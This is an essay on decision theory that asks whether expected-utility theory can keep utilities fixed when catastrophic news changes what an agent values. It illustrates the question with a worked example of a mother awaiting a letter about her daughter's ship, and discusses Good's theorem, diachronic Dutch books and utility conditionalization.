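# Preference stability under catastrophic news in expected-utility theory

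## Utility, probability and learning in expected-utility theory

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent, usually a person, by two sets of numbers. Probabilities measure how confident she is in each way the world might be, and utilities measure how much she values each possible outcome. Her best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers mostly treat this as a theory of how people ought to choose. Economists have often used it to predict how people do choose, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, those predictions are wrong in many real situations.

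In expected-utility theory, learning changes an agent's probabilities but not her utilities. Most news fits this well enough. A weather forecast, for example, changes how likely a walker thinks rain is but not how much she dislikes getting wet. News of a death or of ruin may be different, because it can also change what a person cares about. Afterwards she may be indifferent to everything, or want the opposite of what she wanted before. The problem of preference stability under catastrophic news is whether expected-utility theory can accommodate such cases.

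### States, acts and outcomes

Mara has some savings and a daughter who is at sea. She can spend the money on her daughter's schooling or on a year off work, or she can give it all away. She will learn from a letter, already on its way, whether her daughter's ship is safe or lost. For now, she is 90% confident that it is safe.

Modelling Mara's choice requires a list of *states*, the ways the world might be that she cannot control and is unsure about. The two states here are that the ship is safe (S) and that it is lost (C). *Outcomes* are the good or bad results that matter to her. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. If f is the act of paying for the schooling, then f(S) is the outcome of paying when the ship is safe. These terms come from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the source of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision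 Theory* (2015) calls the best-known normative theory of choice under uncertainty.

Mara's utilities, as she sees things before the letter comes, are these:

| Act | S: ship safe (probability 0.9) | C: ship lost (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| f: daughter's schooling | 10 | 0 |
| g: year off | 4 | 3 |
| h: give everything away | −20 | −20 |

The expected utility of an act f is

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

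where the sum runs over all the states s, p(s) is the probability of s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome that f has in s. For Mara's three acts:

- EU(f) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- EU(g) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9
- EU(h) = 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−20) = −20

So she should pay for the schooling, and by a wide margin. If p is the probability that the ship is safe, the schooling (f) is worth 10p and the year off (g) is worth 3 + p. She would have to become far more pessimistic about the ship, with p below one third, before the year off was the better choice. Giving everything away comes last whatever p is.

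Nothing Mara does with her money affects the ship, so the same two probabilities apply to every row. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* assumes in general that acts are causally and probabilistically independent of states. When this assumption fails, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the formula, but that dispute does not affect Mara's case.

Mara's utilities do not change with the news, even though the schooling is worth 10 in one column and 0 in the other. Paying for the education of a living daughter and paying a school for a daughter who has drowned are different outcomes, and Mara has a utility for each of them now, while she still does not know which she faces. Savage's theory needs outcomes that are specific in every respect that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy cocoa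 or lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome, while "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is specific enough. Without this much detail, Savage's axiom of State Neutrality would be implausible, because it requires the agent to order the outcomes in the same way whichever state she supposes to be actual.

The table leaves out the loss of the daughter itself. Any reasonable valuation would make everything in the second column far worse than everything in the first. But none of the three acts can save the ship, so subtracting 1,000 from each entry under C would lower the expected utility of all three by the same 100 and leave the differences between them unchanged. It is therefore best to read the numbers as measuring how well Mara uses her savings in each state, and to compare them down a column. The choice between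 the schooling and the year off depends on the schooling being better by 6 if the ship is safe and worse by 3 if it is lost.

### What the utility numbers mean

Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists now usually take it to measure preference, so giving one outcome a higher utility than another just means that the agent prefers it. The agent's preferences need not be selfish. Mara's utility of 10 for the schooling can come entirely from what she wants for her daughter.

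In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed a way to represent preferences with numbers, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took up. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and adjust the chance until she is indifferent between them. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If we had assigned Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok would have a utility of 4. The formula u′ = 4u + 1 converts the first scale to the second.

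An agent's preferences determine her utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit. If u represents them, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Doubling all of Mara's utilities and adding 50 gives her acts expected utilities of 68, 57.8 and 10, in the same order as before. So the 0 in her table does not mean "worthless", and an outcome has no absolute amount of utility, only a position relative to other outcomes.

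The agent's *utility ranking* is the order, from worst to best, in which her utility function places outcomes. What she should do also depends on the size of the gaps in utility between them. Suppose a walker likes best to be dry with her hands free, next best to be dry and carrying an umbrella, and least to be wet, and the probability of rain is 0.6. If her utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it, although her ranking is the same. News could therefore alter Mara's choice by changing the gaps between her utilities without changing their order, so the claim that her utilities survive the news covers the gaps as well as the order.

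Savage showed that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function and one utility function, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, together represent her as maximising expected utility. The axioms are demanding. They require her to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including nonsensical ones, such as an act that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather in a state where the weather is cold.

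### Learning from the letter

Decision theorists model learning as getting the answer to a question. The possible answers form an *evidence partition*, a list of things the agent might learn, exactly one of which must be true. Each item on the list is called a cell. The question of whether it is sunny or rainy has two cells. The question that Mara's letter will answer also has two, S and C.

The items on the list need to be chosen carefully. In one of Neth's examples, a stranger at the race track offers an opinion about which horse will win. The listener learns only that the stranger holds or professes this opinion, since the stranger may be lying or clueless. Mara, too, learns only what somebody has written to her. From here on, she is assumed to be certain that the letter is accurate, so learning what it says amounts to learning that it is true.

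*Conditionalization* is the rule for revising probabilities once the answer is in. After learning E, the new probability of A is the old probability of A given E:

p_E(A) = p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E),

provided that E had a probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this down into a procedure. Give every possibility that E rules out a probability of zero, then multiply the others by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

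The letter leaves little to calculate, because it moves the probability of one state to 1 and the other to 0. Vaguer news illustrates the rule better. Suppose Mara's 0.9 for the ship's safety is made up of 0.6 for its docking on time and 0.3 for its docking late, and some days before the letter she hears that it did not dock on time. The 0.6 goes to zero, leaving 0.3 for late and 0.1 for lost. Dividing each by their total, 0.4, gives 0.75 and 0.25. Late is still three times as likely as lost, which seems right, since the news fits both equally well. The schooling is now worth 7.5 and the year off 3.75, so Mara keeps her plan, though she has more reason to worry.

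One argument for these rules is based on betting. Someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its negation will pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 for a certain $100. Philosophers have extended this kind of argument to revisions of probability that break conditionalization. Others argue that probabilities are estimates of what is true and that following these rules makes the estimates more accurate.

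A real person may still fail to conditionalize. Neth gives the example of a stroke, and argues that even a rational agent should not be certain that she will conditionalize. This uncertainty has consequences for I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off.

E's being true is also different from somebody's learning E. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, points out that "how likely is this, given E?" and "how likely is this, given that I learn E?" can have different answers. The belief one forms in response can matter too. In her example, she is choosing a pet and has an uncanny ability to match your guesses. If you believe the pet is red, she picks a red salamander; if you believe it is spotted, she picks a spotted one; and if you stay neutral, she flips a coin. On learning that she has bought a salamander, it seems rational to be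 50% confident that it is red. Yet if you had been fully confident that it was red, it would have been red. Horowitz concludes that conditionalization is a bad plan, because people judge a plan by the results they expect from carrying it out, but that it is still good to be disposed to conditionalize. She is concerned with beliefs, but the loss of the ship and Mara's learning of it are also two events, and the second has its own effects on Mara.

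### The ranking of outcomes and the ranking of acts

Mara ranks acts as well as outcomes. Outcomes are what she cares about for their own sake, while she cares about an act, such as paying a school, for what it may bring about. Learning is meant to change her ranking of acts and to leave her ranking of outcomes alone. With the utilities of the first table, the expected utilities run as follows:

| Act | Before the letter | After learning S | After learning C |
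|---|---|---|---|
| f: daughter's schooling | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| g: year off | 3.9 | 4 | 3 |
| h: give everything away | −20 | −20 | −20 |

If Mara learns that the ship is lost, she will prefer the year off to the schooling. On the standard account, her view of what is worth having stays the same. She always thought that if her daughter were dead, a year off would be a better use of the money than school fees, and now she knows her daughter is dead.

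That account rests on the *fixed-utility assumption* that learning changes an agent's probabilities but not her utility function. Neth states it explicitly ("I assume your utility function remains fixed through learning"). In a footnote, he sets aside cases in which learning does change the utility function, perhaps in what philosophers call a transformative experience. State Neutrality cannot replace this assumption, because it governs only the preferences an agent has at one time, including those she has on the supposition that some state is actual, while the fixed-utility assumption connects her preferences at two times.

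Mara's *conditional preference*, given C, is how she now ranks her options on the supposition that the ship is lost: year off, schooling, giving everything away. Her *post-news preference* is how she ranks them once she has read the letter. If she conditionalizes and her utilities stay fixed, the two must agree. Ramsey noticed that how strongly someone believes p given q can differ from how strongly he would believe p if he became certain of q, because "knowledge of q might for psychological reasons profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs". There is no obvious reason why such knowledge could not alter his utilities too.

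News is *catastrophic* here when the agent's preferences after it differ from those that her earlier utilities and conditionalization would give, because the ranking itself no longer holds. News can be terrible without being catastrophic. If Mara reads that the ship is lost, grieves, and still ranks the year off first and giving everything away last, with the same distances between them, the theory has described her correctly. But she arrived at the 0, the 3 and the −20 in the second column when she thought her daughter was very probably alive, and the letter might change those numbers too.

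## Which arguments need utilities to stay fixed

Two well-known arguments about learning assume that utilities stay fixed. They are I. J. Good's theorem about free information and the diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets that philosophers use to argue that people should conditionalize. If the letter might change what Mara wants, some steps of these arguments may fail for her.

### Good's theorem

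Suppose Mara can either pay for the schooling today or read the letter first and then decide. Reading it costs nothing and leaves the same three acts open to her. Good's 1967 theorem implies that reading first is never the worse plan. Good meant that nobody can foresee being worse off for having information, not that information always leads to better results, since even true information can mislead. Ramsey and Savage gave similar arguments, according to Neth.

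For the proof, let EU_E(f) be the expected utility of act f given E, calculated with Mara's present utilities.

1. The expected utility of any act is the average of its expected utilities given each thing she might learn: EU(f) = Σ p(E) · EU_E(f).
2. Let f* be the act that is best now. Choosing now is therefore worth Σ p(E) · EU_E(f*).
3. If she learns E before choosing, she will choose an act for which EU_E is highest. Reading first is therefore worth Σ p(E) · max EU_E(f), where the maximum is over all her acts.
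4. For every E, max EU_E(f) is at least EU_E(f*), because f* is one of the acts she can still choose. So the sum in step 3 is at least as large as the sum in step 2.

In short, an average of maxima is never less than the maximum of the averages. For Mara, the two sums are:

- Choosing now: 9.0, the expected utility of the schooling
- Reading first: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3

The letter is worth 0.3 to her because there is a 10% chance that it will lead her to switch from the schooling to the year off, which would then be better by 3. It would be worth nothing if the same act were best whatever was in the letter.

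Steps 1, 2 and 4 involve only the utilities Mara has today. Step 3 is a prediction about what she will choose later, and it depends on three assumptions: she conditionalizes, she maximises expected utility, and her utilities are still the ones she has now. Neth includes the third assumption in the definition of free information, which requires that the agent choose among the same acts before and after learning and that the outcomes have the same utilities. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz's reconstruction of the proof also includes the assumption that the agent's basic desires do not change.

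Good's own argument may not have needed utilities to stay fixed. Graves (1989) points out that Good was considering someone who already has a body of evidence and wonders whether to use all of it, so only her current utility function matters. Graves wanted to show what is special about information that a person could get later, and he described the result as an extension of Good's argument. When the agent has to predict a later choice, her later utilities matter too.

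### If the letter reverses Mara's ranking

Now suppose that if Mara read that the ship was lost, she would want above all to give everything away. She would still conditionalize correctly and still choose whatever she then ranked highest. By her present utilities, reading the letter first is now worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.0.

Paying the school today is worth 9.0, so she should leave the letter unopened and pay. This assumes that once she pays, she has no savings left to give away if she hears about the ship from someone else. The recommendation follows from expected-utility theory itself. Good's theorem does not apply, because step 3 is false in her case.

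Reading first can be worse for Mara even if she is not certain that her ranking would reverse. If the probability of a reversal, given that she reads of the loss, is r, then reading first is worth 9.3 − 2.3r, which is less than 9 once r is above 3/23, or about 13%. At that threshold, the overall chance of a loss followed by a reversal is only about 1.3%, because the ship is probably safe. That is enough to make free information not worth having, because by her present utilities giving everything away is much worse than her other options.

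Step 3 requires only that, after each possible piece of news, she chooses an act that is best by her present utilities, given that news. If grief reduced the value of the year off from 3 to 1, she would still prefer it to the schooling, and reading first would still be worth 9.3 by her present utilities. Her utilities can change quite a lot without violating the requirement when she has only three acts to choose from, though a smaller change might violate it if she had more.

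There is no obvious way to include Mara's later view in the sum, although it may seem unfair to judge her later choice by her earlier utilities. After reading the letter, she would think that giving everything away was exactly right. Suppose her new utilities after the loss were 10 for giving everything away, 3 for the year off and 0 for the schooling. Replacing the old −20 with the new 10 gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, which makes reading the letter look like an excellent idea. But the zero of the new scale is arbitrary, so we could also subtract 100 from all three new utilities, and the sum would then be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0. We cannot add the old utilities to the new ones without a rule that puts them on a common scale, and the new preferences do not provide one.

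Neth mentions in a footnote that Good's argument also fails when one person decides whether somebody else should learn more before choosing, as Good noted in 1974. If Mara's preferences reverse, her later self is rather like somebody else. The present Mara has no reason to want her later self better informed if that self will use the information to do what the present Mara thinks worst.

Learning can also make an act less attractive without changing the agent's basic desires. In an example that Schwarz adapts from Bradley and Steele, you would rather read a crime novel than a biography because you enjoy the suspense. Somebody offers to tell you who the villain is. If you accept, you will still enjoy suspense, but the novel will no longer provide it and you will prefer the biography, so you should refuse.

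Schwarz traces the problem to the assumption that the things you might learn form a partition. If you hear who the villain is, you learn both who it is and that you now know it. Your enjoyment depends on whether you know, and hardly at all on who the villain is. A full description of each thing you might learn would therefore have to include your knowing it. But then the descriptions don't cover every possibility, because none of them is true if you stay ignorant.

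Perhaps the year off would be worth 3 to Mara only if she could still hope, and much less if she learned from the letter that her daughter was dead. Her present utilities can allow for that if the outcomes include what she knows. The reversal is different, because Mara now ranks giving everything away last even supposing that she has read the letter and knows that her daughter is dead.

### Doubting one's future beliefs

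Neth's main objection to Good concerns another part of step 3, the assumption that the agent is certain she will conditionalize. In his first example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or play safe and get nothing. As things stand, either bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so she should play safe.

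Before choosing, she can find out how the first flip landed. If she conditionalizes, this will make no difference. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second flip will land the opposite way from the first. She would then bet, and by her present probabilities the bet would still be worth −$0.50. Finding out is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, so she should decline to do so.

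The first flip gives Ann no useful information in this example, so Neth gives a second example in which it does. The coin now has an unknown bias. If the first flip lands heads, Ann should become 2/3 confident that the second will too, and likewise for tails. She can play safe, make a moderate bet that wins or loses $1, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. At a confidence of 2/3, the moderate bet is worth $1/3 and the reckless one −$2. If she conditionalizes, she will make the moderate bet and gain from looking. But with probability ε she will overreact and make the reckless one. (Neth has her confidence jump to 0.9, but the two bets are tied at $0.80 there, so it would need to jump slightly higher.) The expected value of looking, in dollars, is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7.

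Neth also proves two general results. Both assume that, once the agent has learned something, the way she updates gives her no further clue to which act is really best. The first result, which also assumes a sufficiently rich range of outcomes, is that if there is any chance she will not conditionalize, she should refuse free information for some set of options. The second is that doubts about how she will update can never make information more valuable to her than it would be without those doubts.

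Something like the second result is true of Mara. Whatever she would choose after reading of the loss, it cannot be worth more by her present utilities than the year off, which is the best act in that state. So the prospect of changed utilities can reduce the value of the letter below 0.3, but it cannot increase it. (The same proviso applies: the change in her utilities must not be a further clue to which act is best.)

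Ann's utilities never change. If she bets on tails after seeing heads, she has misjudged the odds, and she can already see that this would be a mistake. She therefore has good reason not to trust her later self with the decision. Mara, however, would judge the odds correctly and give her savings away because that was what she then wanted. It is less clear that she has good reason to distrust her later self, since wanting something different is not a mistake about the facts.

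This difference bears on Neth's explanation of why people avoid information in real life. He suggests that people turn down medical tests partly because they fear drawing unwarranted conclusions from the results, and that the same fear could be a reason to grade papers blind or not to check a stock portfolio every day. He admits that there are rival explanations. People may not maximise expected utility, may have imprecise probabilities, or may simply dislike bad news. He does not list changed utilities, since he has set them aside. But someone who refuses a test for a fatal disease may trust herself to understand the result and still fear that she would stop caring about her work or her friends. We could not tell from her refusal alone which explanation was right.

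### The diachronic Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss, although she considers each bet fair. In a *diachronic* Dutch book, she makes some of the bets before learning something and others afterwards. Lewis (2010), in *Why conditionalize?*, recalls writing the argument down in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller then published it with Lewis's permission.

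Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, gives a version with numbers. Aggu is about to watch two flips of a coin that he believes is fair. If the first lands heads, conditionalization would leave him 50% confident of heads on the second. Aggu will instead become 90% confident of tails, because he will think that tails is due. Before the first flip, a bookie sells him three bets, each at the price that his present probabilities make fair:

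| Bet | Pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1 if both flips land heads | 0.25 |
| First tails | 0.5 if the first flip lands tails | 0.25 |
| First heads | 0.4 if the first flip lands heads | 0.20 |

Aggu has now paid 0.7. If the first flip lands tails, he gets 0.5 back and has lost 0.2. If it lands heads, he gets 0.4 back, and the bookie offers him 0.1 to take a new bet, under which he must pay 1 if the second flip lands heads. Aggu accepts because he is now only 10% confident of heads, so the offer seems fair to him. He has then lost 0.2 however the second flip lands. If it lands heads, he wins 1 on the "both heads" bet and owes 1 on the new one. If it lands tails, neither bet pays anything.

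A simpler set of bets in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* gives a general formula for the loss, q(p − p′), where q is the probability of the news, p is the probability that results from conditionalizing on it, and p′ is the lower probability that the agent adopts. For Aggu, the loss is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2. If p′ is higher than p, the bookie reverses all the bets. The loss is smaller when the news is less likely. If q were 0.1, as it is for the loss of Mara's ship, the same error would cost only 0.04, but the bookie could compensate by raising the stakes.

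According to Neth, Brian Skyrms added that the bookie can give back some of his guaranteed winnings to make every bet better than fair, so that Aggu has a positive reason to accept each one. He also added that nobody can construct such a book against someone who conditionalizes. Together with Aggu's losses, this seems to make a strong case for conditionalization.

### What a unit of money is worth after the news

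Aggu is sure to lose 0.2 units of money. To count this as a loss in what he cares about, Neth assumes that Aggu's utility is linear in money. The argument also needs money to be worth the same to him before and after the flip. Suppose instead that if the first flip lands heads, a unit of money becomes worth m to him, where before it was worth 1. (To say even this, we have to assume a common scale for his old and new utilities, which Mara's reversal did not give us.)

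If m is positive, Aggu still accepts 0.1 for the last bet, because m multiplies both what he receives and what he might have to pay. The value of the whole series to him depends on how he uses his money. If he cares only about his final balance, he has lost 0.2m after heads. But if he would have spent the 0.7 before the flip, he gave up something worth 0.7 to him then, and the 0.5 he gets after heads is worth 0.5m, so his result is 0.5m − 0.7.

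| Value of a unit of money after heads (m) | Result after heads, if only the final balance counts | Result after heads, if each payment counts when he makes or receives it | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.4 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

If only the final balance counts, Aggu loses whatever happens for every positive m, so the Dutch book still works after this kind of change. It fails if money becomes worthless to him, because he no longer minds the loss after heads. He is also indifferent between all prices for the last bet, so we can't infer his beliefs from his accepting 0.1. If m is negative, as it might be for Mara if she wanted above all to be rid of her savings, he is glad to have lost the money.

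When the timing of payments matters, a much smaller change is enough. Once m reaches 1.4, Aggu no longer loses anything after heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a related problem that Rowbottom raised in 2007. The seller of a bet can use the money immediately and may have to pay out only later, which is often worth more than paying now and perhaps being repaid.

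The usual remedy is to set the payoffs in units of utility instead of money. This works if Aggu already thinks, before the flip, that money would be worth m to him after heads. The bookie can then divide each payment after heads by m, and the Dutch book still works. But then Aggu's utilities have not changed, because they always depended on how the coin landed.

Converting the payouts does not work if Aggu values money at 1 before the flip, however the coin lands, and comes to value it at m only after seeing heads. Suppose m is 2. If the bookie halves the payout of the "first heads" bet from 0.4 to 0.2, the bet is worth only 0.1 to Aggu before the flip, so he will not pay 0.2 for it. If the bookie leaves the payout at 0.4, it is worth 0.8 to Aggu when he collects it. No conversion suits both his earlier and his later utilities.

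### A certain loss without a wrong probability

A change in utilities can also expose somebody who conditionalizes perfectly to the bets that ruined Aggu. Suppose a second bettor starts with Aggu's probabilities and, like him, values money equally in every state. She buys the first three bets at the same prices he did. When the first flip lands heads, she correctly remains 50% confident of heads on the second. But seeing heads changes her utilities, so that a unit of money is now worth 1 to her if the second flip lands heads and 9 if it lands tails.

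The bookie offers her 0.1 for the last bet. If the second flip lands heads, she will lose 0.9 units of money worth 1 each. If it lands tails, she will gain 0.1 units worth 9 each. She thinks these equally likely, so she considers the bet fair, with an expected utility of zero. She accepts, and loses 0.2 units in total however the coin lands.

A bookie who saw only the prices could not tell the two bettors apart. Aggu has the wrong probabilities, while the other bettor has the right ones but her utilities have changed. The bets show that, after the first flip, each accepts a price they would have rejected before it on the supposition of heads. We can blame this on a bettor's beliefs only if we assume that their utilities stayed the same. Skyrms's result that conditionalizers are safe needs the same assumption.

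The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar criticism of David Christensen's argument about bets made at a single time. Christensen considered "simple agents", who value only money and value it linearly. He argued that if their probabilities break the rules of probability, they justify bets that are sure to lose, and so such probabilities are defective in anyone. But the defect in a simple agent lies in the combination of her beliefs and preferences, and the same beliefs might be harmless in someone with different preferences. In a diachronic Dutch book, a single bettor may have different preferences before and after the news.

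### Do the arguments claim that utilities must be stable?

A defender of Good or Lewis could reply that none of this refutes either argument, since neither was meant to show that utilities must be stable. Good's theorem is that free information cannot make an agent worse off in expectation if she will conditionalize and then maximise the utilities she has now. Mara does not meet that condition, so she is not a counterexample. Lewis was arguing about belief, and it makes sense to keep everything else the same when isolating the effect of a change in belief.

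This reply seems right, but it limits what the arguments can be used for. Neth describes how philosophers and economists have used Good's theorem to criticise rivals of expected-utility theory. Under some of these rivals, people should refuse free information, or even pay to avoid it, which the critics consider absurd. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, for example, suggested that standard Bayesian theory, given certain conditions on the agent's probabilities, is the only theory they know of that never permits such payments. But Mara is still a Bayesian when she expects her ranking to reverse, and she would then give up as much as 2 units of utility to avoid having to read the letter before choosing. Neth thinks this kind of criticism loses much of its force once we admit that agents can be unsure how they will update, and the same is true if they can be unsure what they will want.

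The Dutch book does not by itself show that utilities should stay fixed. The second bettor lost money for certain, and only because her utilities changed, but a certain loss is not always a sign of irrationality. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that there is also such a book for Reflection, the principle that people should defer to the probabilities they will have in future, and that this principle faces many compelling counterexamples. Neth argues that people who are unsure how they will update can rationally accept bets that add up to a certain loss, and compares this to buying insurance. We would need a separate argument that a person's later preferences ought to agree with her earlier ones to show that the second bettor did anything wrong.

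## Whether a change of preference can be described as a change of belief

If the letter makes Mara want to give everything away, some economists and philosophers would first try to explain this as a change in her beliefs, even though it seems obvious that her utilities have changed. Perhaps she has only learned something, and what she cares about most deeply is the same as before. If we could explain every apparent change of preference this way, expected-utility theory could keep utilities fixed whatever the news.

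### Becker's thesis

In 1977, the economists Stigler and Becker defended a strong version of this view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"). They complained that economists too readily explained behaviour by differences or changes in tastes and then looked no further. They proposed to assume that tastes are stable and much the same in everyone, and to explain behaviour by prices, incomes and information. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) describes this as the hypothesis that people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes. Only the claim that tastes are fixed matters for Mara, because her tastes could be fixed even if nobody shared them.

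Stigler and Becker treat the things people buy as means to something more basic. They explain an addict's growing use of heroin by a constant taste for euphoria, which heroin helps to produce, rather than by a growing taste for heroin. Using heroin now makes euphoria harder to produce later, and since addicts will not settle for much less euphoria, they use more and more heroin. They explain fashion in a similar way. Somebody who liked shoulder pads in the 1980s and later disliked them may have wanted social distinction all along, and shoulder pads stopped providing it.

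Mara's switch from the schooling to the year off fits this pattern well. Suppose she values her daughter's having a good life. School fees can help with that while her daughter is alive, but no amount of money can once her daughter is dead, so Mara spends her savings on something else.

The method works less well for heroin. The drug acts on the brain, so if preferences are states of the brain, it probably changes some of an addict's basic preferences. Severe grief could do the same. The fixed-taste explanation is also not always simpler. For heroin, it requires an underlying commodity called euphoria, a rising cost of producing it and a demand that hardly responds to that cost. These assumptions can be as ad hoc as assuming that someone's tastes have changed. Becker's thesis is therefore more convincing as advice to look first for new information or new costs than as a claim about all behaviour.

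### Letting utility depend on the state

Bad news often changes what an act is worth without changing anyone's utility function. One way to model this is *state-dependent utility*, which depends on both the state of the world and what the agent gets. "The school fees are paid" is then a single outcome, worth 10 to Mara if the ship is safe and 0 if it is lost. Savage would instead count paying for a living daughter and paying for a dead one as two outcomes. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) uses a simple decision theory that allows either reading, because it assigns utilities directly to pairs of an act and a state. For Mara, all three approaches give the same table.

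Her switch to the year off after learning C therefore requires no change in her utilities. How bad the news is doesn't matter either, because subtracting the same amount, d, from every utility under C to account for the loss of her daughter leaves the differences between the acts unchanged. A person can consider an event the worst thing that could happen to her and still have a stable ranking of what to do if it happens.

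The size of d matters if an act can affect the probability of C. If Mara could pay for a lifeboat that cut the chance of losing her daughter from 10% to 9%, and d were 1,000, that reduction alone would be worth 10 units to her, more than the 9 she expects from the schooling. But once the ship is lost, nothing she does can make C less probable, so d is again irrelevant to her choice, and the news is not catastrophic merely because it is bad.

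### Conditional desirability

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory makes the same point in a different way. Jeffrey assigned both probabilities and *desirabilities* to propositions, so "the ship is lost" has a desirability of its own. The desirability V(A) of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways in which A might be true, weighted by how probable each is given A. Anything already certain has a desirability of 0, since it is no news. Within this theory, we can define the *conditional desirability* of A given E as

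V(A given E) = V(A and E) − V(E).

The conditional desirability of A given E is how much better or worse it would be to have A as well as E than to have E alone. Suppose that losing her daughter lowers desirability by 1,000 on Mara's old scale. The desirability of C together with the schooling is then −1,000, with the year off −997, and with giving everything away −1,020. V(C) is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely Mara thinks she is to choose each act if the ship is lost. If she is almost sure that she will pay the school, V(C) is close to −1,000. Subtracting V(C) removes the badness of the news itself and leaves only what Mara can still affect. The conditional desirabilities are therefore about 0, 3 and −20, as in the second column of her table. (Jeffrey would choose a different zero, but it cancels in the subtraction.)

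These numbers describe her conditional preferences, which she has now. They predict her post-news preferences only under a further condition. Let V′ be her desirability function after she learns C. She is then certain of C, so V′(C) is 0, and the schooling together with C is exactly as desirable as the schooling alone. It follows that

V′(schooling) = V′(schooling given C).

This holds however much her desires have changed, because both sides use her new desirabilities. To predict V′ from V, we must also assume that becoming certain of C leaves her conditional desirabilities given C unchanged, so that V′(schooling given C) = V(schooling given C), and likewise for her other acts.

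*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) makes an invariance condition of this kind part of its account of how beliefs change preferences. A similar condition for beliefs, called Rigidity, requires conditional probabilities to stay the same. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (Bradley 2005) argues that Rigidity can fail, and concludes that conditioning belongs to the "art of judgment" and is not a valid rule of inference. If learning C only makes Mara certain of C, both conditions hold. If it also makes her wish to be rid of her money, Rigidity may still hold, but the condition in Bradley (2007) does not.

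### Updating utilities instead of probabilities

Even when learning does nothing more than make E certain, an agent does not have to record it in her probabilities. She could keep those as they were and change her utilities, by giving every outcome a utility of 0 in the states that E rules out. Michael Nielsen's *Preference Change and Utility Conditionalization* (2022) has the usual name for this kind of procedure in its title. For Mara, after she learns C, the two methods compare as follows:

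| Act | Probability of C raised to 1, old utilities | Probability of C kept at 0.1, utilities under S set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| f: daughter's schooling | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
| g: year off | 3 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| h: give everything away | −20 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) = −2 |

Each right-hand figure is a tenth of the left-hand one, so the options stay in the same order and the gaps between them keep the same proportions. The method also works for less decisive news. When Mara heard that the ship had not docked on time, two states remained possible: late, with probability 0.3, and lost, with probability 0.1. If she keeps these probabilities and counts only those two states, the schooling scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 3 and the year off scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Dividing by 0.4 gives 7.5 and 3.75, the expected utilities she would get by conditionalization.

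The general reason is simple. Setting utilities to 0 outside E means ranking each act f by

Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over the states in E,

and conditionalizing means ranking it by the same sum divided by p(E). Since p(E) is the same positive number for every act, dividing by it cannot change the order. The 0 is not special, either. If Mara gave every act a utility of 100 under S, each would score 90 more, and the order would still be the same.

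The equivalence depends on her acts not affecting the probability of E. Suppose act a has a 50% chance of making E true and act b has a 90% chance. If E is true, a is worth 4 and b is worth 3; otherwise both are worth 0. Then a is better given E, but b has the higher expected utility, 2.7 compared with 2. Nothing Mara does affects the ship, so this problem does not arise for her.

Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating her utilities and leaving her probabilities alone. He thinks there are good arguments for updating utilities and not just probabilities, and he argues that nothing justifies decision theorists in requiring people to revise their beliefs rather than their desires in the light of evidence.

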